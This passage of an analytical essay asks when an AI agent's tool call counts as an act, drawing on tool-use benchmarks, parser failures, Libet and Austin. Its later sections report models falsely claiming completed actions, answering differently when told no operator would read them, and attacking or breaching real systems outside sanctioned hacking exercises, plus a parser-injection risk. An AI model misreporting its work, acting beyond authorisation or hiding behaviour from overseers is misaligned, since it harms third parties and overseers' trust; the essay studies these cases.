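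The standard criticism is that the early activity may be an urge, or preparation for a movement that the person has not yet decided to make, rather than a decision. Libet also averaged recordings aligned to the moment of movement, so they could not show how often similar activity occurred without a movement. Aaron Schurger and others proposed in 2012 that the build-up is largely random fluctuation, and that people move when it happens to cross a threshold. On that account, the decision comes late, and the earlier activity only makes it more likely.

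The experiments on models avoid some of these problems. The researchers trained their probes on requests that led to calls and on requests that did not, changed the early state as well as recording it, and did not rely on anyone's memory of a clock. But the main criticism still applies, because a tendency that makes a call likely can exist before anything is settled. Wu and colleagues even found something that resembles a threshold. As they gradually increased the steering strength, the activations moved smoothly from one tool's average towards another's, but the name the model wrote changed all at once. A state can therefore support good predictions when it is close to the point of change but has not reached it.

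The comparison with Libet's volunteers is also imperfect because they had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, whereas Maria's agent has a request to act on. Any system that responds to requests would be expected to show a strong early tendency to send an email, so this tendency doesn't threaten the idea that the agent chose. Written reasoning also differs from the volunteers' reported urge, because each reasoning token enters the context and affects the tokens after it, while the urge was supposed to indicate when awareness began.

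### Whether a steered call is the model's own

The model emitted a correctly formatted call to set the volume to 100, and the music would have got louder if the application had run it. But it seems odd to say the model chose this, since experimenters caused it by adding numbers to the model's activations.

The steered call was poor evidence of what the model would do for a particular user, because the experimenters added the same vector whether the user wanted a song or a weather report. The model's trained tendencies, by contrast, respond to the request. In the volume example, the steered call no longer depended on whether any available function could do what the user asked. The vector's outside origin can't be the reason to discount the call, since training also comes from outside and produced all of the model's other tendencies.

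The rest of the call may still be the model's own, even if the choice of tool is not. In the steered search, the intervention led the model to name the search tool, but the model turned the user's question into a suitable query. The layer at which the experimenters intervene also matters. At the last layer, steering does little more than raise the score of the tool name's first token. Wu and colleagues found that steering in the middle layers kept 92 to 100 per cent of its effect after they had removed the part that acts directly on the names of the tools. Steering there works through the model's own later computation, so it is more like changing someone's mind than moving their hand.

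Whoever is responsible for the steered call, the model emitted it, and a harness would parse and run it like any other. On each of the four views, the act of sending a steered email would occur at the same point as it would for an ordinary one.

### Small models and yes-or-no choices

All these experiments used models whose activations anyone can read. Most had between 3 and 27 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of most commercial models, and the larger systems that run long tasks may settle on a call differently. Esakkiraja and colleagues also ran their probes on a third model, with 20 billion parameters, but did not steer it because its design needs a different steering method.

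Most of the choices were also between calling and not calling, often with one tool and a single request. Gong and colleagues selected prompts in which a verb determined whether the model called a tool, and they did not examine whether it called the right tool with valid arguments. The study of tool names did not test steering in the middle of a longer task. Maria's agent has more options. It could accept the quote, ask her about the price or look up the caterer's address, in several orders. A direction that separates "call" from "no call" would not distinguish a call that looks up the address from one that accepts the quote.

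### When deciding ends

As far as the evidence goes, a model settles different parts of a call at different times. The choice of whether to make a call can be nearly settled before the first token, at least in small models that don't reason. The arguments depend on the tool's name, which the model writes first. For Maria's email, the model would then still be deciding until about 10:00:05, and producing the call would be part of deciding what the call is.

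Even if an experiment firmly established that the agent had settled on the email at 10:00:01, that would not mean it acted then. If Maria decides on Monday to turn down a caterer on Thursday, she turns him down on Thursday. Those who accepted Libet's conclusion did not say that his volunteers had flexed their wrists half a second before their wrists moved. On theories that identify an act with trying, the act does come before the movement, but trying is also different from deciding, since a person can decide to do something and never try.

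The experiments could, however, help with the blocked call, where software rules out the opening token and the model writes to Maria instead. Researchers could read the call direction just before the blocked token, then steer against it in a second run without the block. If the reading was high and the steering made the model favour text, they would have evidence that the model had been about to call send_email. Its words to Maria could not provide that evidence.

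In the ordinary case, the overlap between deciding and writing fits more than one view of what the agent is. If the agent is the model alone, it would be like a person who works out what to say while writing a letter, so the writing is already an act, but if the agent includes the harness, the writing could still be deliberation. We can't tell from the activations which of these is the agent, because the model could compute the same numbers whether or not the code that reads its output is part of the agent.

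## What malformed and failed calls show

In the run that Maria approves, every step works, and the four views differ only on when the agent emailed the caterer. When a step fails, they also differ on whether the agent did anything.

A malformed call is output that looks like an attempted call, but the harness cannot parse it or it breaks the tool's declared format. A failed call parses, but then is refused, raises an error or has no effect. Neither description covers a model that announces a call but never writes it, or a harness that runs one call twice.

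| Failure | Maria's case | Emission view | Parsing view | Execution view | Extended view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced call | The model writes "I'll email him now" and stops | No call | No call | No act | Nothing began |
| Unreadable text | The call is in a form the parser does not accept | Called send_email | No call | No act | Stopped after emission |
| Wrong format | The call has no recipient | Made a defective call | Depends on where parsing ends | No act | Stopped at the format check |
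| Non-existent tool | The model calls email_caterer | Emitted a call to nothing | No call | No act | Began something that could not finish |
| Refusal | Maria rejects the draft | Called send_email | Called send_email | No act | Stopped at approval |
| Execution error | send_email runs, but the mail server is down | Called send_email | Called send_email | Acted, but emailed nobody | Stopped during execution |
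| Success without effect | The harness returns "message accepted", but the message bounces | Complete act | Complete act | Complete act | Unfinished |
| Double execution | The harness runs one call twice | One act | One act | Two acts | One process with two results |

All four views agree about the announced call, but it is still a problem for the emission view. "I'll email him now" also consists of tokens, so anyone who holds the view has to explain which tokens make up a call, and that means mentioning a format that the model learned in training or that whoever wrote the harness set.

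If a send_email call has no recipient, the parsing view can count it as a call or not, depending on what parsing means. The agent called send_email if parsing means only reading a function name and some arguments, but not if it includes checking them against the declared format.

Researchers classify the same failures differently depending on their purposes. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) sorts them roughly by step: the call never starts because it is malformed, its arguments are wrong, the tool raises an error, or the tool works but its output makes the task fail later. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) puts missing parameters, unknown tools and errors reported by the tool into one class. *ToolFailBench* (2026) has a still broader category, "Tool-Skip", for every case in which the model produces no valid executed call. A model that never wrote to the caterer and a model whose call crashed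 could therefore get the same label.

### Scoring the call or scoring what it does

A benchmark for tool use can score the parsed call, or run the call and score the result. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used version of the parsing method, which compares syntax trees that break a call into its parts. For Maria's email, the tree would have send_email at the top and the recipient, subject and body below it. According to *APIGen* (2024), the check covers the function's name, the required parameters and the types of their values. The leaderboard has also had a category in which software runs the calls, and *The Breeze 2 Herd of Models* (2025) reports both kinds of score.

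For Maria's agent, the parsing method would score the call at 10:00:05 and the running method at 10:04:07, when the result comes back. The scores can differ if the mail server is down, because a correct call then fails when it is run. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) reports this kind of problem with the leaderboard's calls to live web services, where scores were brittle because services were unavailable or limited the number of calls.

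A call can also run without error and still be useless. In *PluginEval*, Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark by letting models propose calls and then running them. Without a check on the content of the results, their method's rate of accepting bad calls rose from 0 to 78 per cent.

The choice of method determines which step the benchmark treats as the one that matters, but it is weak evidence about where the agent acts. Patil and colleagues value syntax trees because the method scales to thousands of functions, a practical advantage. Neither method starts from the model's raw output, so both miss calls that the parser failed to read.

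*UniACE* (2026) instructs a language model judging tool calls to treat a tool result in the agent's record as confirmation that the model made the call. The inference is usually safe, but a result shows only that something ran the tool. The same result would appear if a parser had mistaken an example in the model's text for a call.

### How often models get calls wrong

Xu and colleagues tested five models on 3,000 requests in Chinese. One or more tool calls were needed for 2,500 of them, and the other 500 were designed to prompt a call the model should not make. A language model compared each reply with reference calls that people had verified. Three human reviewers agreed with its judgments on 94 to 97 per cent of a sample of 300.

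| Model | Missed a needed call | Made the call with wrong arguments | Made a call when none was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.7% | 17.1% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% | 18.5% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3% | 18.8% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.3% | 20.9% | 24.2% |

The first two rates are shares of the requests that needed a call, and the third is a share of the requests that did not. Mistakes about dates and times were the most common kind of wrong argument for every model. The rates depend heavily on how hard the requests are. When the researchers raised the share of easy requests from 40 to 60 per cent, the rate of missed calls fell to between 8 and 22 per cent.

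The table has no column for calls that software couldn't read. A reply in the wrong format would presumably count as a missed call, although a model that wrote the right call in the wrong format has done something different from one that answered in prose. Other classifications separate the two. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes one with seven error types, including invented function names, wrong argument types and invalid output format. It also reports that native function calling changes the kinds of errors models make more than it removes errors. In tests that required several calls, models in that mode made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 for models that followed a written format.

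Models sometimes invent tool names or parameters. *CostBench* (2025) gives the example of a call to Attraction_Finish when the tool's real name was Attraction_Finish_from_Step1_3Steps. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), a model supplied a "query" parameter to a tool that has no such parameter. These calls are closer to Maria's than a refusal to use tools would be, because the model has plainly started to use a tool and got its name or inputs wrong.

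### A model that announces calls and does not make them

Sun and colleagues told models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. Accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. They report that these models described their intention to call a tool and then produced no valid call. Across five versions of the instructions, the smaller model made at most 11 calls on 2,250 tasks, and the larger one made none.

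The smaller model did even worse than it had without tools, when it answered 42.7 per cent of a slightly larger set of tasks correctly. When told to reason first, it may often have promised a call but neither made it nor answered the question.

The model could write calls. In a separate test without the instruction to reason, the researchers started its reply with the opening characters of a call whenever their probe indicated a tool was needed. At the setting that forced the most calls, accuracy was 79.9 per cent, about the same as the model's ordinary result. So the model probably failed at switching from prose to the call format.

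On all four views, a model that writes "I'll email him now" and stops has not called send_email. Whether it tried is harder to answer. Nothing prevented the model from writing the call, so its case differs from that of the patient whose arm somebody held down. It is more like a person who says she is about to get up and stays in her chair. Her remark is some evidence that she meant to get up, but it isn't an attempt.

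Some models have not learned the format for tool calls at all. The clearest examples are base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues could identify the right tool from a base model's activations in 69 to 82 per cent of cases, but the model wrote the tool's name in only 2 to 10 per cent. They suggest that later training connects this information to the output. Until then, the activations are evidence about which tool suits the request, but there is no call to which any of the four views could apply.

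### Calls that no parser read

Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, studied calls that a model writes but software does not recognise. They call an output masked when

C(Y) = 1 and P(Y) = ∅

An independent check may find an intended call in the model's text even though the parser returns nothing. The application then receives an ordinary reply with an empty list of calls, just as it would if the model had answered in words.

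In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0.00 on simple Python calls from the Berkeley leaderboard with the set-up recommended in its model family's documentation, and 0.96 with software written for that particular model. The weights, test cases and scoring were the same, but the chat template and the parser were different. All four combinations of template and parser were then tested on 200 requests. Changing only the template or only the parser produced no readable calls, while changing both produced 196.

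A different template can lead the model to write something different, so these scores do not quite compare identical output. To avoid this problem, Wang and Sang also ran a program to extract the calls from the stored text of the original 100 replies that had scored zero. It found 97 with the right structure, and 92 of those passed the leaderboard's own check. The calls had been in the replies, but without the wrapping that the parser needed. A search of 4,254 replies found none that the parser had wrongly rejected, so it was working as designed.

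Wang and Sang gave five Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, 100 programming problems and a tool that tests code. The software reported no calls from any of them, but a pattern-matching rule found apparent calls in 0, 4, 21, 36 and 80 of the replies, from the smallest model to the largest. On the view that the act occurs when the call is parsed, all five models did equally little. This is hard to accept for the largest model, which wrote a recognisable call in four out of five replies.

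The researchers also trained a model twice by reinforcement learning, changing only the parser. Their records allow a rough count of acts under three of the views.

| Parser in training | Outputs that looked like calls | Parsed calls | Times the tool ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not match the model's format | 8,689 | 10 | 10 |
| Matched the model's format | 17,608 | 16,912 | 16,844 |

With the matching parser, the emitted, parsed and executed counts are close. The last two differ by 68 because some outputs contained several calls and the harness ran only the first. With the mismatched parser, counting emitted calls gives over 800 times as many acts as counting parsed or executed ones. The model also emitted fewer calls in that run than with the matching parser, because a conversation tends to end when no result comes back, which leaves fewer chances to call again. In a single run of 150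 steps, the extra experience with the tool did not make the model better at the final test. The model trained with the matching parser solved 427 of 542 problems, compared with 430 for the model trained with the mismatched parser.

Formats also affect what the model writes. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) replaced JSON, the usual notation for calls, with two more compact notations. When they changed only the notation of the tool descriptions and results, and Mistral-Small-24B still wrote its calls in JSON, its score on part of the Berkeley leaderboard fell from 89 to 53 per cent. This is a failure of emission, because the model wrote worse calls after reading the same information in a less familiar notation.

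### One missing bracket

Suppose that Maria's agent writes the following, where A stands for the caterer's address, S for the subject and M for the message:

`{"name": "send_email", "arguments": {"recipient": "A", "subject": "S", "body": "M"}`

The string opens two curly brackets and closes only one. A strict parser reports an error, so Maria never sees a draft. A tolerant parser adds the missing bracket and returns a call to send_email with three arguments. Maria approves the draft, and the caterer gets the email.

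On the emission view, the agent did the same thing in both harnesses. On the parsing view, it called send_email only where somebody had installed the tolerant parser. On the execution view, it also acted only there, but the reason is that the function ran only there.

A letter with half a postcode presents a similar choice. One sorting office works out the address and delivers the letter, and another returns it. The writer posted the same letter in either case, but she told her friend the news only if it arrived. Likewise, the model's contribution is the same whichever parser is used, but whether the agent emailed the caterer depends on the parser.

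Someone who holds the parsing view can reply that "calling a function" is more like telling than like posting, because a call has to reach something that takes it as a call. That is a reasonable account of the word "call", but it does not show that the bare model acted at 10:00:05 in one harness and did nothing in the other, when the tokens and everything that produced them were the same. The parsing view is more plausible if the agent includes its harness, because the same model in two harnesses is then two agents. They can differ in what they do, just as two people with the same intention can differ in whether their hands are steady enough to carry it out.

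A tolerant parser also raises the question of who wrote the arguments it repairs. The bracket is an easy case, because only one completion fits the string without adding words, and neither Maria nor the caterer could notice the difference. Software often rewrites what a model writes without anyone thinking of it as an author. In Kutschka and Geiger's experiments, for example, the agent's code decoded each call from its compact notation and rewrote the arguments in JSON before running the tool.

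Suppose a limit on output length stops the model after it has written "We accept your quote of £900" but before it can add "provided that it includes the wine". The parser closes the quotation marks and brackets, and the draft is ready for approval. The model wrote every word of the draft but did not decide to accept the quote unconditionally. Neither did the programmer who wrote the repair rule, who had never heard of the caterer. Maria can adopt the message as her own by approving it, but she can't tell that a condition is missing unless the harness marks the repair.

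A parser might also repair the function's name. If the model calls email_caterer and the harness substitutes the closest name it has, the harness has chosen the function. This hardly matters if send_email is the only tool, but if send_message is also available, the harness decides something the model left open. The important difference seems to be that the model remains the sole author of a repaired call when its output allows only one reading, but shares authorship with the software when the software has to pick one.

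When a call is malformed only because the model was cut off, researchers can check whether the repair matches what the model was writing. They can restore the text up to the break, remove the limit and let the model continue several times. If nearly every continuation closes the message at once, the repair added only the missing punctuation to the model's argument. If most continuations add more content, such as a condition about the wine, the repaired argument leaves out something the model was going to write.

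Developers can also prevent errors by restricting the tokens that a model can produce. Wang and Sang gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 programming problems and one tool, run_tests. On 23 of them, the model called the function it had been asked to write, such as check_password_strength, which did not exist as a tool. With the official template, it still made 22 such calls. A strict setting, which rules out invalid calls during generation, reduced them to zero and raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 61. With this setting there was no faulty string to repair, and the log contains only correct calls to run_tests. On the emission view, these calls are the model's acts, although the software had left it no other tool to name.

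### When text that only quotes a call runs

Software can also find a call where the model made none. Suppose Maria asks the agent how it would accept the quote, but doesn't tell it to accept. The model explains and includes a complete call to send_email as an illustration. If the harness detects calls by pattern matching and has no approval step, it runs the example, and the caterer receives an acceptance that nobody decided to send.

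The model emitted the tokens, the harness parsed them, send_email ran and the email arrived. Any view that requires only one of these four steps therefore implies that the agent emailed the caterer. This is wrong, because the model mentioned the call without using it, much as a teacher who writes "I resign" on a blackboard to show how to spell it has not resigned. So the views need a further condition about what produced the tokens. On the causal theory, the condition would be that an intention to send the email caused the call in the right way.

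It is difficult to write a rule that separates real calls from text that resembles them, using the text alone. Wang and Sang designed a rule to recognise real attempts to call run_tests and reject copied tool descriptions and placeholders. People who checked 40 of the outputs it had marked as clear calls agreed with 36. A harness that ran everything the rule accepted would therefore sometimes run text that was not a call. The checkers rarely disagreed with each other, which suggests that readers can usually recognise a real call even where a simple pattern cannot.

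Special tokens help a parser distinguish a genuine tool call from an example written in ordinary text, because the example lacks the token that opens a call. A parser that accepts calls without that token loses this protection. Developers therefore have to choose between rejecting more genuine but malformed calls and running more examples by mistake.

Quoted text can also change a genuine call. TOON, one of the compact notations that Kutschka and Geiger tested, drops most brackets and quotation marks and relies on indentation. They cite a finding by Alshaer that text supplied by an attacker can be read as one of the structure's own fields. If Maria's agent quoted a supplier's note in its message, and a line in the note named another recipient, a badly protected parser might take that line as the address. The model would have emitted a call to email the caterer, but the harness would have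 executed a call to email someone else. On the emission view, the agent never tried to email that person, while on the execution view it emailed them unintentionally.

### Errors, second attempts and double execution

An agent can recover from a failure only if it gets information about the failure. A masked call returns nothing, so the model has no reason to try again.

Wang and Sang's data illustrate how much depends on whether the software can read a model's calls. They counted rescues, problems that a model solved after its first program had failed. With mismatched software, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had no rescues in 100 problems. With matching software, it made 84 readable calls and had nine rescues. The total number of problems it solved rose from 53 to 62, but that gain could have been chance. Five models of the related Qwen2.5-Instruct family, from smallest to largest, made 1, 11, 63, 77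 and 88 readable calls and had 0, 3, 6, 14 and 23 rescues. Larger models are probably also better at correcting a program after reading the test results, so readable calls don't explain the whole rise.

Recovering from a failed parse takes extra tokens even when it succeeds. Kutschka and Geiger found that each failed parse set off another round of reasoning. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on, these extra rounds outweighed the savings from the compact notations, and the model used 8 or 11 per cent more tokens than it did with JSON, depending on the notation.

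A retry can also go wrong when the first attempt succeeded. Suppose send_email passes the message to the mail server, but the confirmation gets lost. If the harness then runs the function again without a new call from the model, the model has produced one call and the caterer has two acceptances. This is one act with two effects on the emission view and two acts on the execution view. Counting two acts is reasonable if the agent includes the harness, but much less so if the agent is the model alone, because the model did nothing between the two executions.

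If the harness instead reports a time-out and the model writes the call again, there are two acts on the emission view as well. The model's aim, if it has one, is still to accept the quote once, just as someone whose phone line goes dead may call back and repeat her message without having decided to say it twice. *ToolMATH* (2026) counts a call as repeated when a model uses the same tool with the same arguments after the tool has already run. By that rule the second email is an error, even though the harness had reported that the first attempt failed.

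Programmers commonly guard against double execution by attaching an identifier to each request, so that a server ignores a second request with the same one. The harness can keep the old identifier when it resends a call, but a new call from the model normally gets a new identifier, so the server executes it even if it repeats an earlier call. An engineer could instead compute the identifier from the recipient and the message, but then Maria could not deliberately send the same reminder twice. Choosing an identifier means deciding which requests count as the same act, and the record of tokens and function runs does not determine that.

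### Misfires and abuses

J. L. Austin lectured in 1955 on utterances such as "I promise" or "I name this ship", which do something when a person says them. He noticed that they can fail without being false. In a misfire, the speaker goes through the procedure but doesn't perform the act, as when a man says wedding vows while still married to someone else. In an abuse, the speaker performs the act but is insincere, as when someone makes a promise she doesn't intend to keep.

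Malformed calls closely fit Austin's account of misfires. He thought that an act misfires if there is no accepted procedure for it, as when a model calls a tool nobody has provided. It also misfires if the circumstances are wrong, as when a model calls the second step of a procedure before the first has supplied the necessary input. These were the most common failed calls in *CostBench*'s tests. Finally, an act misfires if the speaker carries out the procedure incorrectly, as with a missing bracket, or leaves it unfinished, as when a length limit cuts the message short.

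Austin added that a speaker whose act misfires has still done something. A married man who goes through a second wedding has not married again, but he has committed bigamy. This helps the emission view account for masked calls, since a model can do something definite without calling a function.

Whether the call Maria refused was a misfire depends on what the agent was doing. If the procedure for emailing the caterer includes her approval, the call resembles a bet that nobody accepts, which misfires. If the call was a request to her, the agent succeeded in making the request, and she turned it down.

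None of the eight failures in the table is an abuse. An abuse requires a gap between the act and what the speaker thinks or intends, so only a model that has thoughts or intentions could commit one. The closest is the failure *ToolFailBench* labels "Result-Ignore", in which a model calls a tool and then doesn't use the result. This resembles asking a question without caring about the reply, but it could equally be carelessness rather than insincerity.

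A tool call quoted as an illustration is in neither group. Austin set aside words an actor speaks on stage because the actor is not using them seriously. Two actors who exchange vows in a play are not married afterwards, and a parser that runs a quoted call is like a registrar who watches the play and records the marriage.

Crashes, bounced messages and double execution also fall outside Austin's scheme, because they happen after the call has succeeded as a call, just as a warning that nobody heeds has still succeeded as a warning. In Goldman's terms, a misfire is a failure of conventional generation, in which a rule makes one act count as another, whereas a crash or a bounced message is a failure of causal generation.

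## Records of agents in tests and in use

Maria may never see her agent's tool calls. She reads its messages, such as "I've accepted the caterer's quote", and would need the harness's log to find out whether the agent made a call, whether the call ran and what it reached. Developers and evaluators compare models' statements with logs and publish some of their findings in incident reports and in system cards, which describe a developer's tests of a new model.

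### Reports with no call behind them

A model sometimes tells the user that a job is done without making the tool call. If the log contains no call to send_email, then on all four views the agent has emailed nobody, but it is less clear what went wrong in its report to the user.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in two tests. In the first, OpenAI counted misleading claims in the models' final messages on programming tasks, such as claims to have completed an action, used a tool or checked a result. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In the second, the task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

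Maria can't tell from these ratios how often she would get a false report. OpenAI picked the programming tasks to provoke dishonest answers and left out the instructions that its own products use to discourage them. The programming test also groups several kinds of claim, so inventing a check counts the same as inventing an email.

Users complained about similar behaviour in o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the blogger thezvi objects that the model "just says things", many of them untrue, and quotes a user who found it putting made-up information into his email drafts.

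The word "liar" is stronger than this evidence supports. A person lies only if she asserts something she believes to be false. The context of Maria's agent would contain no call and no result, so the agent could recognise that its statement was false, but models don't always use the information they have. One sign of lying is that a statement changes with the audience. Anthropic reported such a change in September 2026, though in a different kind of statement. Researchers replayed a hacking exercise and asked Claude Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of its answers, and in 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic calls the effect modest and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

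Not trying is a different fault from lying, because it concerns the missing call rather than the report. A clerk who leaves letters in his drawer and tells his employer that they have gone has done both. Maria's agent did not try to email the caterer if it produced no part of a call and nothing blocked it from making one. In OpenAI's search test, the model had no working tool, so it could be blamed only for not saying so.

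The model may also have treated writing as doing. Much of what people ask of a language model is finished once the text exists, so a model that has written a poem in its reply can truthfully say so. If Maria's agent writes the whole email to the caterer in its reply, the email lacks only the format that would make it a call. People make a similar mistake when they compose an answer in their heads and later remember sending it. A bare model should make this mistake even more easily, because it both drafts an email and calls send_email by producing tokens.

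Researchers could test these explanations by replaying a run from just before the report, once with a genuine call and result in the context and once without them. If the model claimed success equally often, its report would not depend on whether it had acted, so it would be more like a stock phrase than a lie. Asking the model what it did is a weaker test, because it answers from its context. Anthropic found that two newer models nearly always admitted to biased reasoning when researchers questioned them about runs that other models had produced. A model might likewise claim to have sent an email that another model sent.

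### Results that the model writes itself

A model can also emit a proper call and then, if the stop string fails to halt it, write "message accepted" itself before send_email has run. The harness may still run the call, in which case the model's account happens to be right. If the harness does not run it, the caterer gets nothing, but the context contains a call followed by a result, as it would after a success. If the model then tells Maria the quote is accepted, it has been misled by a result it wrote itself.

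On the emission view, the agent called send_email and was wrong only about what happened next, while on the execution view it never acted. The invented result doesn't change either conclusion, because a result is evidence that a function ran only if the function produced it.

Evaluators also have models invent tool results on purpose. OpenAI took 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had given to earlier agents, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra write a new final turn. Another model supplied the tools' responses, sometimes after running code in a rebuilt copy of the workspace. OpenAI then showed a third model the original and the replay and asked which was real. It chose the replay 42.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. So a reader of the log could often mistake an invented result for a real one.

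### Calls that reach a stand-in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used the same technique to study what Astra does when a hacking exercise is very hard and internet access seems to have been left open by accident. Astra could not reach a real network, and other language models simulated every tool call. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

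OpenAI writes that Astra "performed a range of malicious actions", all in simulated environments. AISI's post is titled "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". (A supply-chain attack puts harmful code into software that other people rely on.) The phrase "in simulations" may refer to the place where Astra attacked something, or it may work like "in the play" in "Macbeth kills Duncan in the play", which does not imply an actual killing.

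OpenAI's replays raise the same question. In one example, OpenAI reports that Astra used a service's secret key without permission and read chat messages with it. The model that simulated the tools presumably wrote those messages.

Simulation can replace different parts of the chain. The table shows what would happen to Maria's email in three arrangements, all of which return "message accepted" to the model.

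| What receives the call | Does send_email run? | Does the caterer get the email? | Comparable tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model, which writes a plausible result | No | No | AISI's simulations with Astra |
| Real code connected to a dummy mail server | Yes | No | Anthropic's hacking exercises, as planned |
| Real code connected to a real mail server | Yes | Yes | Anthropic's exercises when the internet was open by mistake |

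On the execution view, the dummy server and the real one are alike because the named function runs in both cases. The case where a model makes up the result is different because the function doesn't run. Someone who thinks the agent did something different when a real caterer got the email must therefore either appeal to the effect, as on the extended view, or hold that running a function against a dummy server is a different execution.

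The comparison also depends on the model reading the same things in each arrangement. If it can tell from its context that the tools are fake, its calls may differ. In OpenAI's replays, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models. During AISI's test, Astra also often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the target is fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do on the internet.

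### When the targets were real

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

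The models reacted differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on, in some runs because it thought the company was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, dismissed the idea, and released harmful code that ran on 15 outside machines. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that a company was real.

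In July, Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had, "arguably reasonably", believed that the systems were simulated. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its assessment. It wrote that it should not have relied on the models' statements about their beliefs to make such strong claims about what they believed. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from its run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. In the run itself, the model's written reasoning clearly called the evidence real in about 1 per cent of cases. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing its task, and that the model had been reckless.

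AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in late July 2026, during a hacking exercise for which AISI had deliberately given agents internet access. Seven models attempted the exercise 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. These included attempts to deceive real people into accepting harmful code, which a human reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

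It is uncertain how far the agents recognised that the people were real. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that, according to AISI's technical report, models at one point seemed to recognise the "real GitHub", a public code-sharing site. AISI had not told them what they were forbidden to do online. In a passage of the same report quoted by Simon Willison, AISI describes the targets as "in practice" real people and organisations, but this does not establish what the model thought its actions were reaching.

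### Judging the agent and judging the outcome

Suppose an actor fires a pistol that the props department has told him is a harmless replica. It is loaded, and he kills a colleague. He had pulled the trigger in the same way at fifty rehearsals. It is equally natural to say that he did what he had always done and that this time he killed someone.

The remark that he did what he had always done supports the emission view. If a stand-in for send_email returns the same text as the real function, nothing on the model's side differs between the two runs. On the execution view, an engineer who swapped one function for the other after 10:00:05 would change what the agent did without changing the model. The emission view also explains why evaluators learn about Astra from attacks that harmed nobody, since on this view the tests contain the acts they want to know about.

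The emission view also fits the way evaluators sometimes give credit. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and issued a command to abandon it. The command had no effect because of a fault in the harness, and the model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. On the execution view, the model never abandoned the task. Anthropic nevertheless says these attempts are a large part of why it is less concerned about this incident, although the model went on to break into an outsider's system.

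The best case for the execution view is that verbs such as "breach", "delete" and "email" describe bringing something about. Anthropic had outside organisations to notify after its exercises went wrong, whereas AISI had nobody to notify after its simulations. Treating the agent as having done the same thing both times leaves out what those organisations would care about most. Evaluators can also learn from a simulation without the emission view, just as a flight simulator can show how a trainee would handle an engine fire although she has never handled one. And if the agent includes its harness, replacing the code that runs its calls replaces part of the agent, so the test is evidence about a similar system.

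A defender of the emission view can accept that only the agent on the open internet breached anyone. If one event can have many descriptions, the model's output in the real case can be described as a breach because of what it led to, while the output in the simulation can't. The two sides then agree about every event in the log but still disagree about whether the breach is part of what the agent did or a consequence of it.

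Whichever side is right, judging the agent takes different evidence from judging the outcome. Anthropic conflated the two in July when it wrote that the line between an aligned action and a harmful one depends on the model's understanding of its situation. That understanding matters to whether the model behaved well, but one organisation's database, with several hundred rows of data, was exposed regardless. Similarly, the reviewer who refused the harmful code in AISI's incident improved the outcome, but the agent deserves no credit for that.

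To judge the agents, Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence and observed whether the models' actions changed.

| Model | What researchers changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added strong hints that the system was real | Acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent |
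| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was a long-established business | Accessed the company's system in 67 per cent of replays, compared with 69 per cent before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that forbade access | Accessed it in 23 per cent, mostly without changing anything |
| Internal research model | Made the company look fictitious | Never stopped, compared with stopping in 5.5 per cent before |
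| Internal research model | Added a line to its reasoning stating that the company was real | Always stopped |

In about 88 per cent of replays with the hints, up from about 11 per cent without them, Mythos 5 said in its reasoning that the target might be real, but its actions hardly changed. Opus 4.7 responded more to whether it had permission than to whether the company was real. No single log could have revealed these differences, because each records only what the model did with the evidence it got in that run.

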